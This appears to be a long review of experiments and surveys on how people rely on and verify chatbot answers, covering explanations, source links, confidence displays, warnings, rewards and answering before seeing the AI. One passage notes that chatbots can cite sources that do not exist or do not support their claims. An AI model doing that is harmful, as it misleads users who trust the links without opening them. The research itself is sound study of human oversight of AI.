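Chatbots usually follow an answer with a paragraph of supporting details, even when the user hasn't asked for an explanation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effects of these explanations and whether links to sources work better. In their main experiment, 308 US adults answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictitious chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

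Kim and colleagues produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. ChatGPT wrote a fluent paragraph for each. The links came from a search chatbot, and all led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
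| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Opened a link when Theta was right | – | – | 28.2% | 25.0% |
| Opened a link when Theta was wrong | – | – | 27.9% | 22.1% |

Explanations mainly made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, raising agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by almost five. Links made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, raising agreement with right answers by about six points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by ten.

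Subtracting the second row from the first gives a rough measure of discrimination. When people saw only the answer, it was −11 points, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones. Adding links raised it by 16 points, to about +5, while people's average readiness to agree hardly changed. Adding links to an explanation improved discrimination by only about eight points. That smaller gain may be due to chance, but people also opened slightly fewer links when they had an explanation to read.

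The explanations also seem to have satisfied people's curiosity. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, people wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time. With an explanation, this fell to 28%, and people were more confident in their own final answers. So an explanation can discourage checking even when it contains nothing that helps people check.

### Who opened the links

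Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. Participants were no more likely to open a link when Theta was wrong, so they weren't focusing their checks on the answers that needed them. In a smaller study where 16 people thought aloud in front of a researcher, the click rate was 64%, compared with 26% in the online experiment, so people apparently check more when someone is watching.

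Opening a link took time and often didn't help. People who opened one spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question, while those who didn't spent 1.08 minutes. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link rejected its answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The links may not explain this difference, since careful people may both open links and answer better anyway. All participants received the same payment, so they had little reason to spend the extra minute.

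People who were shown links but didn't open them rejected wrong answers slightly more often than people who were shown no links (24% against 19.5%). If clicking caused the better decisions among people who clicked, it accounts for a little over half of the links' benefit. The website names may have given people hints, or seeing the links may have reminded them that the answer could be wrong.

People could detect some errors without opening a link. One ChatGPT explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which makes the share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People still agreed with these answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Kim and colleagues didn't plant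 the contradictions, so the gap may also reflect other differences between the three questions where they appeared and the rest.

Theta was wrong far more often than real chatbots, which gave people more reason to be suspicious. The experiment also shows what good links can do, but some chatbots provide worse ones. Kim and colleagues note that chatbots can cite sources that don't support their claims or don't exist. Such links could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy to anyone who doesn't open them.

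### Evidence on the same screen

Checking an AI's answer is easier when the evidence is on the same screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites. Everyone could open two source documents by clicking boxes beside the verdict. In early trials of this design, people became so absorbed in the documents that they often ignored the AI. The researchers then limited people to five minutes per claim and changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether they would use the AI's verdict or do more research.

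Even after these changes, participants named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong and however certain it was. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but turned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. A later thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), adds that explanations in this experiment did not increase over-reliance, and that participants often used the documents to identify explanations that were persuasive but misleading. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result, because people who can easily compare an explanation with its source may be harder to mislead. But the evidence that the documents were useful is partly self-reported, and people can call a document useful without having understood it.

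People can also become more convinced of an error after reading a source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians first answered dermatology questions alone. They then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

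When a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if he or she thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one seemed to. Since the procedure required everyone to judge the sources, a low verification rate can't explain this result. The check itself seems to have misled physicians, much as the man with the train ticket would feel reassured by finding "28 days" in a paragraph about season tickets.

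The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 48 such cases. Its cause is also uncertain, because Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive sources at random, and physicians who already found the AI's answer tempting may have read its sources more generously. Trusting a supportive source was still a reasonable rule, since the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most physicians found such a source, compared with 65.8% of the others. The rule failed when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, and physicians had no easy way to recognise those cases.

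### Showing where the doubt is

A confidence display can help a user decide where to look for evidence, though it provides none itself. An AI might have high confidence that a disease comes from bacteria but low confidence about how long the symptoms last, and a single score for the whole answer would hide the difference. In an experiment with eight medical questions, Villavicencio and colleagues compared three ways of showing uncertainty with no display, keeping the answers the same. They showed each version to 48 people.

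The first display was a bar giving one percentage for the whole answer. The second divided the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, and showed them in a diagram with a percentage on each. The third coloured individual words, with darker red for words the model had been less likely to choose. Everyone could open links in the answer or use a search panel, and the software logged both.

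| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Opened links | Searched the web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 82.7% | 51.7% | 55.7% | 34.2% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Claims and arguments | 82.0% | 51.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% |
| Single words | 88.6% | 57.3% | No significant change | No significant change |

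None of the displays significantly improved people's accuracy, and none increased checking. Colouring single words made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that this display reassured people. A mostly uncoloured answer may look as if someone has checked it and approved the uncoloured words. The colours may also have reflected the model's uncertainty about how to phrase a fact, rather than about whether it was true. Some participants found the colours a helpful guide, while others called them "visual noise".

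The diagram of claims and arguments reduced checking the most. People who saw it also reported relying on the AI more, for 74.3% of questions compared with 67.5% among people without a display. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool had summarised "all key information". People seem to have treated inspecting the diagram as checking, although its percentages came from the same model as the answer.

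But the diagram may have reduced checking mainly where checking wasn't needed. People who saw it searched the web for 33.9% of the wrong answers and 15.7% of the right ones. People without a display searched for 34.2% of all answers, with no significant difference between right and wrong ones. If that group searched about equally often for both, the diagram reduced searches on right answers and barely changed searches on wrong ones. Link clicks followed the same pattern (20.4% for wrong answers and 11.8% for right ones), but these figures don't fit the overall rate of 31.8%, so the searches are better evidence.

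In this experiment, people with the diagram checked less than people without a display but accepted almost exactly as many wrong answers. That may be an improvement for someone with little time. Villavicencio and colleagues see the fall in checking as a risk, and it would be one if it led people to accept more errors.

The evidence that the other displays directed people's checks is weaker. People who saw one score for the whole answer said they had searched the web for 51.2% of wrong answers and 39.7% of right ones, but there was no clear sign of this difference in the logs. People who saw coloured words did not check wrong answers significantly more than right ones. The experiment also can't show that dividing an answer into claims is what matters, because each display used a different graphic and a different way of estimating uncertainty. The diagram was the only display that set out arguments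 against the answer, and people may have learned more from those than from the percentages.

### Errors that carry no mark

People also disagree about what a confidence score means. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?*, some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or as how well the answer agreed with a source. One participant treated high confidence as a replacement for her own checking, taking it to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

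The same paper describes an experiment in which 5,151 US adults each saw one chatbot answer, some with a high or low confidence label. The researchers assigned the labels regardless of whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers labelled high at 3.77 on average and those labelled low at 3.62. Whether an answer was actually right changed its average rating by about the same amount. Both effects were small, and the experiment recorded only people's opinions of the answers, not whether they checked them.

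Participants who learned that the answer was wrong lost more trust in the chatbot if it had seemed confident. The interviewees likewise minded a confident error much more than a correct answer with a low confidence score. *When Should I Trust This?* therefore suggests that displays should lean towards caution. Such displays would mark more errors but also more correct statements, and users might stop paying attention to the marks.

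A display based on a model's own confidence cannot mark errors that the model makes with high confidence. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 statements, ten of which are wrong, and marks 20 as doubtful. If six of the errors are among those 20, a user who checks only the marked statements will check six errors, compared with an average of two if she checked 20 statements at random. But the other four errors are among the 80 unmarked statements, which now look safer. If the chatbot is overconfident and only one of the marked statements is wrong, the user would do better to check 20 at random. To find out whether the marks help, she needs to check some unmarked statements too.

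## Warnings, rewards and answering before seeing the AI's answer

Links and confidence marks help only people who use them, and most people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a link. A designer or employer can also try to make people more willing to check, without teaching them a skill or giving them more evidence. The easiest way is to warn them. Other ways are to pay them for being right or to have them give their own answer before they see the AI's.

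### General warnings

ChatGPT's warning reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak and colleagues tested it on 186 fourth-year medical students, only some of whom saw the warning. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses, then read an argument for the other diagnosis, supposedly from ChatGPT. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the warning did not change how students responded to this advice.

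The cases were deliberately ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses, so the students had no clear error to find. The trial therefore can't show whether the warning helps people spot mistakes, but it suggests that the warning doesn't make them more reluctant to change their minds.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had a better result with a different disclaimer in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They asked 400 US adults to answer two difficult logic questions from the law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Everyone answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time. For a quarter of the participants, the advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", because the chatbot might not know the full context. Two other groups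 got advice with uncertain words highlighted, or advice that implied an answer without stating it.

The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the AI's:

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% |

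All three changes made people follow wrong advice less often, but only the disclaimer did so without also making them follow right advice less often. With the disclaimer, people's discrimination score (*d′*) works out at about 0.70, compared with 0.26 for plain advice.

It is hard to say how the disclaimer could have done this. Bo and colleagues had asked people not to consult outside sources, so people could verify the advice only by thinking again, and those who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as those who didn't. The final answers of those who saw it were not significantly more accurate. The improvement may also be due to chance. Bo and colleagues tested each of the three changes four times, once on the logic questions and three times on the jars, using a different definition of following the advice each time. Of these 12 comparisons, only the disclaimer on the logic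 questions showed a significant improvement in telling good advice from bad (*p* = 0.04).

In the jar task, the disclaimer seems to have made people more cautious in general. Fewer of them adopted the AI's number almost entirely, both when it would have improved their estimate (39%, compared with 47% for plain advice) and when it wouldn't have (21%, compared with 32%). Only the second drop was statistically significant.

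In both experiments, people answered alone before they saw any advice. A disclaimer may have less effect on people who have no answer of their own.

### Specific warnings

Users can't work out which answers to doubt from a warning that appears beside every answer, like the word "Verify" in Skitka's simulator. The experiments in *Warnings and Endorsements* tested a warning that appeared only on some cases.

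An AI that predicts house prices, for example, may do well on houses like those it learned from but badly on a castle. A sensible user would correct its predictions more for the castle. Participants who saw a mixture of ordinary and unusual cases corrected both by similar amounts. They were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than people who saw only one kind. Warning them about the unusual cases cut their distance from the best possible prediction by 35% on average, endorsing the ordinary ones cut it by 28%, and doing both cut it by 49%.

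Blanchard and colleagues see a similar pattern in research on other AI advice. Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI tended to fail, which helped them detect its errors in three kinds of task. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, however, general information about sources made people more sceptical of AI but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims that an AI had written.

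To give a specific warning, though, someone has to know where the AI fails. A program that takes a few numbers as input can compare each number with the range in its training data. It is much harder to tell whether a chatbot's training data covers a question about an obscure train ticket.

People may also trust the warning too much. *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong* (Horne and Nevo, 2025) reports three experiments on news headlines, in which 1,313 people relied on warning labels even when the labels were wrong. Horne and Nevo consider this reasonable, because the labels people see in real life are mostly correct. But a specific warning is itself a decision aid, so users can make commission errors by obeying a false warning and omission errors by trusting a wrong answer that has no warning.

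### Seeing the same warning every day

Participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment saw the disclaimer four times in about ten minutes, while a regular chatbot user may see one thousands of times. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites earlier research in which people paid less and less attention to repeated warnings, although changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline. Bo and colleagues expect the same "alarm fatigue" with chatbots. They suggest that disclaimers may work best on new or occasional users, and that designers could show them only when errors are especially likely.

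*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested more specific warnings for two weeks, in conditions closer to everyday use. The 45 participants, all frequent chatbot users, had a browser tool that sent each exchange to a second language model, normally from a different company. That model checked for 14 kinds of problem, including invented facts, unjustified certainty and flattery. If it found one, a small label appeared under the answer, which users could click for an explanation.

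Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of AI's possible harms, and one wrote that chatbots "may be inaccurate more often than I had previously thought". But Elangovan and colleagues found that greater awareness did not necessarily lead to any discernible change in behaviour. People found the labels clear, useful and not very disruptive, so the labels had no obvious fault that would explain this, although a label that doesn't interrupt people is also easy to leave unopened.

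### Paying for right answers

Perhaps people don't act on warnings because they lose nothing by answering wrongly. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether money would help. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle or the vehicle a character drives. They could also say they didn't know. Some could consult an AI, which was wrong almost every time because the researchers had picked details that online texts rarely mention.

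In three of the experiments, some people earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by saying "I don't know":

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
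| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With an AI available, people almost stopped saying "I don't know". The same happened in experiment 4, where the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request. People also became much more confident. In experiment 2, unpaid participants rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

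Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was usually wrong. But whether it is sensible to delegate depends on what people know at the time, and the participants had little way of knowing how often this AI was wrong on these questions. The researchers also tried three newer models, which all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. Someone used to such models would have had good reason to answer more questions with an AI's help.

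The drop in correct answers is better evidence of harm. Unpaid people averaged 27.5% correct without AI and 9.2% with it. If they had used the AI only for questions they couldn't answer, its mistakes would have replaced "I don't know", not correct answers. Some people must therefore have missed questions they would have got right without it.

Payment made people consult the AI a little less, with the average falling from 5.27 of the six questions to 4.53 in experiment 3. In experiment 4, where everyone had to see the AI's answer, payment doubled accuracy from 7% to 14%, so it also made people more willing to overrule the AI.

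Most of the harm remained. Under the payment rule, an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. In experiment 3, paid people with AI got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, so on average they would have lost 36 cents over the six questions. Without AI, the average loss would have been about three cents.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would increase "I don't know" answers less when people had an AI than when they didn't, but they found no significant difference. In experiment 3, payment raised the rate of these answers by about six percentage points with AI and nine without it. The researchers didn't record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere, so it's unclear whether payment increased verification.

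### Payment with feedback

Those experiments can't show whether payment would also have made people reject good advice, because the AI was almost always wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 450 people reasoning puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. People could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. About half the participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

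| When people consulted the chatbot | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed its right answers | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed its wrong answers | 80.0% | 57.7% |

People with the reward and feedback followed more of the AI's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones, so they had not just become warier. The gap between the two rates grew from about eight percentage points to 34.5.

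The use of puzzles probably explains much of the difference from the film experiments. People can solve a puzzle if they try harder, and on puzzles without the chatbot, the reward and feedback raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%. Trying harder doesn't help people remember a film detail, such as the colour of a turtle. In experiments 3 and 4, which tested film details, payment did not improve the accuracy of people without AI. Rewards therefore seem most useful when people can find the right answer but don't have enough reason to try.

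The feedback may also have mattered more than the money. It let people discover that the chatbot made mistakes, as the Berlin students did when their aid failed in training. Shaw and Nave always gave the reward and the feedback together, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. Even with both, people followed more than half of the wrong answers.

Time pressure had the opposite effect. In another of their experiments, when the chatbot was wrong, people who used it at least twice got 20.4% of the puzzles right without a 30-second limit per puzzle and 12.1% with one. An employee may have both a reason to be accurate and a deadline.

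Shaw and Nave could pay for right answers because they already knew them. A company that knew the answers wouldn't need to ask the chatbot, so to offer the same reward it would have to pay someone to check at least a sample of the work. There is mixed evidence for holding staff accountable instead, which might cost less. Marcoccia and colleagues cite an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which accountability for accuracy reduced commission errors. Imposed accountability had no significant effect on the airline pilots, however.

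### Answering first

In the third approach, users reach their own answer before seeing the AI's. They can then compare the two, and a disagreement gives them a reason to check.

The idea belongs to a family of designs called cognitive forcing, which make people think before they can accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs with AI advice and found that people relied less on wrong advice than when the AI explained its recommendations. But the better people did with a design, the less they tended to like and trust it. People who enjoy hard thinking also benefited more than others did. Shaw and Nave found that such people were already less easily misled by a chatbot's wrong answers, so cognitive forcing may give less help to those who are more easily misled.

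*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested the order directly with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. One group judged each of 12 classroom scenarios before seeing the AI's advice, another saw the advice first, and a third had no AI. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in front of the class but took notes and finished her tasks. The misleading advice was to call on students at random, on the grounds that her silence showed a lack of engagement. A panel of seven experts had decided that silence alone was not enough evidence for that conclusion.

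For each scenario, the trainees chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it, and Yan counted an answer as right only if both matched the experts' choice. On the half of the scenarios where the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first had 1.9 times the odds of a right answer compared with those who saw the advice first (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.6), and 60% lower odds of copying the misleading plan and reason in full. Both groups could reconsider before giving a final answer, so a second chance doesn't explain the difference.

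Judging first could also make people stick to their own mistakes when the advice is good. On scenarios with sound advice, trainees who judged first had 18% lower odds of answering correctly. The difference was not statistically significant, but Yan warns that the experiment wasn't designed to show that the two orders work equally well.

Even a small loss on sound advice would matter if most advice is sound. Suppose that trainees who see the advice first are right 30% of the time when it is misleading and 80% when it is sound. Yan's odds ratios imply that trainees who judge first would be right about 45% and 77% of the time, so judging first would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 18% of the advice were misleading. The starting percentages are invented, and the loss on sound advice may not be real, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall to 71% to a rise to 82%.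 But half of the advice in the experiment was misleading, and a procedure that helps under those conditions could lower accuracy with an AI that is wrong one time in 50.

Another experiment suggests why seeing the AI's answer first could matter even for people who check it. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while working with a chatbot. Opening more outside pages did not predict better accuracy, partly because people had seen the chatbot's answer first and looked for agreement with it, as the man with the train ticket does when he scans the terms for "28 days".

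He wouldn't gain much from answering first, though. If he guessed that he had about a month, the chatbot's wrong answer of 28 days would seem to confirm his guess. The trainee teachers had the evidence in front of them and some training in how to interpret it, but a user's guess is a poor check on a fact that he can only look up.

### A semester of thinking first

*Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (Islam, Akgun and Billah, 2026) compared three ways of using a chatbot over a semester in a US university course on data visualisation. It randomly assigned students to think through each task before consulting the chatbot, to use the chatbot freely and then evaluate its output against course materials, or to use it without conditions. All three groups used a small language model that made frequent mistakes. Forty-two students completed all three surveys.

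By the end, students who thought first rated the chatbot's credibility lowest (5.65 after adjusting for their earlier ratings). The average was 6.22 for students who had to evaluate its output and 6.60 for those with no conditions. Only the difference between the students who thought first and those with no conditions was statistically significant, so it isn't clear that requiring students to evaluate the output changed how credible they found the chatbot.

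These ratings combine how willing students said they were to rely on the chatbot with how much they thought its output needed checking. Islam and colleagues didn't report how often students checked the output or how many errors they caught. Trusting an error-prone model less is probably an improvement, but students could have done so without learning which answers were wrong.

### Effort, and whether the effect lasts

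These experiments used such different tasks that their effects are hard to rank. The reward with feedback has the best evidence of helping people tell right advice from wrong, since they followed wrong advice 22 percentage points less often and right advice slightly more often. The disclaimer's best result was a 12-point drop on only two logic questions. Judging first clearly helped against misleading advice but may make results slightly worse when the advice is good.

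Disclaimers are appealing largely because they take almost no time to read. Making people think takes longer, and they may decide that the advice isn't worth the effort. When Bo and colleagues left the final calculation out of the advice about the jars, people had to do it themselves and spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had taken over their first estimate. The share who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved at all towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer has a similar drawback, because people often consult a chatbot to avoid working out the answer themselves.

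There is little evidence that these effects would last without the warning, reward or procedure that produced them. In experiment 2, Marcoccia and colleagues explained the payment rule only once, and it did not significantly change how often people said "I don't know". In experiment 3, they repeated the rule before every question, and people said "I don't know" more often. The repetition may have caused the increase, but the researchers also stopped asking for confidence ratings, which might have been encouraging people to guess. Yan tested the trainee teachers again after about two weeks, but without any AI advice, so that test couldn't show whether they would still make their own judgement before seeing the advice when they had the choice. The students in the data visualisation course followed their assigned procedure all semester.

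By contrast, the Berlin students who had seen one false diagnosis were still checking more thoroughly about two hours later, without a reminder. When a habit doesn't last, software can compensate by asking for the user's own answer every time. That works in a hospital or school that controls which software people use, but someone at home who finds the extra step annoying can switch to another chatbot.

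## What people say about their checking, set against what is recorded

Most of the evidence about everyday checking comes from surveys, because hardly anyone outside experiments plants errors in a chatbot's answers and records who catches them. The surveys' headline figures for the share of people who check AI output range from 17% to 56%. Much of that spread comes from the wording of the questions.

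### "Ever", "always" and "have to"

The widely quoted figure that 66% of employees rely on AI output without checking it comes from University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). The survey, run around the end of 2024, included more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. When asked how often they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information" at work, 34% of employees who used AI said never, 24% rarely, and 42% sometimes or more often. The 66% is everyone who did not answer "never", including people who remember doing it once.

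The same employees also said how often they "verify the accuracy of AI output before using it". About 56% said most of the time or always, 40% said rarely or sometimes, and 4% said never. A journalist could have taken any of these headlines from the two questions:

| Employees who… | Share |
|---|---|
| never verify AI output | 4% |
| rely on it without evaluating it sometimes or more often | 42% |
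| verify it less than most of the time | 44% |
| have ever relied on it without evaluating it | 66% |

Both answers can be true, because someone can verify most of the time without verifying every time. Since 66% and 56% add up to 122%, at least 22% of employees must have given both answers.

The two questions also use different verbs. A manager who reads an AI summary critically has evaluated it, but she has verified it only if she compares it with the original document. Both distinctions can be lost when the findings are repeated. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* keeps the original sense by reporting that 66% "have used AI output in their work without evaluating it". *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites the same survey for the claim that 66% of employees "rely on LLM outputs without verifying accuracy", which replaces evaluating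 with verifying and turns something they have done at least once into a habit.

The second popular figure is that fewer than a third of people check AI output. EY (2025), another accounting firm, surveyed 15,060 people in 15 countries between December 2024 and February 2025. In the German version of its results, 31% agreed with a statement that translates as "I have to check AI results to ensure their accuracy and reliability". EY claims in the heading above this figure that less than a third of users check what AI produces for them. The Decoder's *Americans are among the least likely to review or edit AI-generated output* likewise reports that 24% of Americans say they review AI output.

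But people can agree that they have to do something and still not do it. The man with the train ticket could agree with the statement and not open the link. Someone who checks every figure out of habit might disagree because the AI she uses is nearly always right. Respondents may also have taken the statement as a complaint about quality. The next slide reports that 19% agreed that AI output still needs a lot of editing, and agreement with both statements was high in China and India and low in France.

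Surveys report lower rates of checking when they count people who "always" check than when they count those who check "most of the time". National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*, a press release about another survey, reports that 17.4% of AI users say they always verify AI-generated information and about 12% say they rarely or never do. The headline counts the remaining 70% or so among those who don't "consistently" check. Wording also affects the figure for people who seldom check. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports that 35% of the more than 1,000 US workers surveyed by the résumé company Resume Now review output "rarely or only occasionally". The samples differ, but including "occasionally" probably explains part of the gap between 12% and 35%.

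People's answers would also change if they were asked only about important work. In *Calibrated Trust*, 11% of participants said without prompting that they adjust their trust to the situation. One participant would never trust ChatGPT on important, complex questions, but relied on it heavily for everyday questions and purchases. Asked how often they check, that person could truthfully answer "always" for important work and "rarely" for AI output overall. A refund deadline could count as important or everyday, and people who wrongly treat a question as trivial won't report the missing check as a lapse.

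*One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) has the best recent sample of workers, but its survey included no questions about checking. Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July 2026. They recruited people by randomly selecting addresses, so the panel wasn't limited to volunteers who had found the survey online. Across tasks where they used AI, workers used 66% of the output unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%.

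This 66% is a share of output, not of people, so it doesn't confirm the figure from Melbourne. It also measures editing rather than checking. A worker may spend an hour confirming that a report is right and change nothing, or rewrite every paragraph to sound friendlier without checking a number. Workers used only 6% of the output unchanged, so most of them edited at least some of the text.

### Clicks and conversations

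Records of what people do don't depend on how a survey question is worded or on what people remember. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 for *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*. When Google displayed an AI summary, people clicked on a link inside it in 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one.

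The 1% is compatible with the press release above, in which 46% of AI users say they manually check the sources that AI tools provide, because the 1% is a share of visits and the 46% is a share of people. If 46% of people opened a source once in every 50 summaries and everybody else never did, the log would show clicks in about 0.9% of visits. The people in the survey could therefore all be telling the truth even if almost every answer went unchecked.

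Pew's figure doesn't measure how many of those answers needed checking. Someone who looks up an actor's age loses nothing if the summary is a year off, and someone else may only have wanted a reminder of a fact she knew. A person who read the summary and believed it looks the same in the log as one who never read it. A click on an ordinary result also isn't counted as a check of the summary, although a second source is better evidence than a page the summary was based on. The drop from 15% to 8% doesn't prove that summaries stop people from clicking, because the searches that produce summaries may be ones that a sentence can answer.

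Conversation logs have nearly the opposite gap. Anthropic's study of Claude conversations could detect a user who typed a doubt about a fact, but not one who checked it in another tab. Adding the clicks in Pew's data to the questions in Anthropic's wouldn't give a verification rate, because they come from different people using different tools, and many checks appear in neither dataset.

### Asking people and watching them

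To judge how accurately people report their checking, researchers need to compare what people say with what those same people do. In *The role of site features, user attributes, and information verification behaviors* (2007), a study of websites with 574 participants, Andrew Flanagin and Miriam Metzger compared how much people said they verified information online with how much they verified during the study. People who said they verified more tended to verify less. People with more experience of the web said they verified more.

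If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, a survey would overstate checking but still identify the most careful people. With a negative relationship between reported and recorded checking, it can't identify them either. Some participants may really have been careful at home and seen no reason to be careful with a site that a researcher had chosen for them. Their answers would then be more honest, but they still wouldn't predict any better what the same people do next.

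Later studies also found gaps between reported and recorded checking. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people without a confidence display reported more web searches than the software logged. In the study by Brodsky, Lodhi and colleagues, most college students said they would look for another source first but rarely did. Both gaps are differences between group averages, so they don't show whether the people who claimed to check the most checked the least, which is what Flanagin and Metzger found.

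The chatbot research that does compare individuals mostly found no relationship between what people reported and what was recorded. Questionnaire answers in the French workshop study didn't predict students' scores. *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (Nizamani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which people's ratings of their awareness of their own thinking didn't reliably predict how far they trusted a model's output. How well people evaluated the output depended heavily on whether they knew enough about the subject. A manager who wants to know which employees will catch an AI's mistakes in a contract would probably learn more from testing their knowledge of contracts than from asking them how carefully they think.

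### Why honest people get it wrong

Some of the error comes from people wanting to look good, which psychologists call social desirability bias. The University of Melbourne and KPMG warn that employees may have underreported complacent use even though the survey was anonymous. Employees have a reason to deny relying on output without evaluating it, so the true share who have ever done so is probably above the reported 66%. They also have a reason to claim that they usually verify output, so the true share who do is probably below the reported 56%.

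People also disagree about what a check is. One employee may honestly say she verified a report because she read it twice and it sounded right, and another because he asked the chatbot whether it was sure. Even a precise question has limits, because the Berlin students who looked without taking in what they saw could truthfully have reported checking everything.

Memory causes a third kind of error, which anonymity can't prevent. When Mosier and colleagues asked airline pilots to describe how they had reached their decisions in the simulator, the pilots tended to remember cues that they would have expected to see but that had never been there. A pilot who believed the false fire message had good reason to think the other indicators had agreed, and could easily mistake that inference for a memory.

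An office worker could make the same mistake about checking a source. If she usually opens the link and the answer turned out to be right, she may sincerely remember opening it this time. Such false memories would be most common among people who know what a proper check involves, since they know what they should have seen. Training people in the steps of a check could therefore also help them give a convincing but false account of having done one.

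### Literacy and confidence

A study led by Aalto University in Finland found that people who knew more about AI judged their own work with it less accurately. According to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from the Finnish computing institute HIIT, about 500 people took part in two experiments with logic questions from the US law school admission test. Half of them used ChatGPT. They estimated how well they had done, and the researchers promised extra money for accurate estimates.

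People did better with ChatGPT, but they overestimated how much better. Normally the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. This pattern vanished among people using ChatGPT. Those who considered themselves more AI-literate were more overconfident. Inflated estimates cost participants money, which makes it less likely that they were just trying to impress the researchers.

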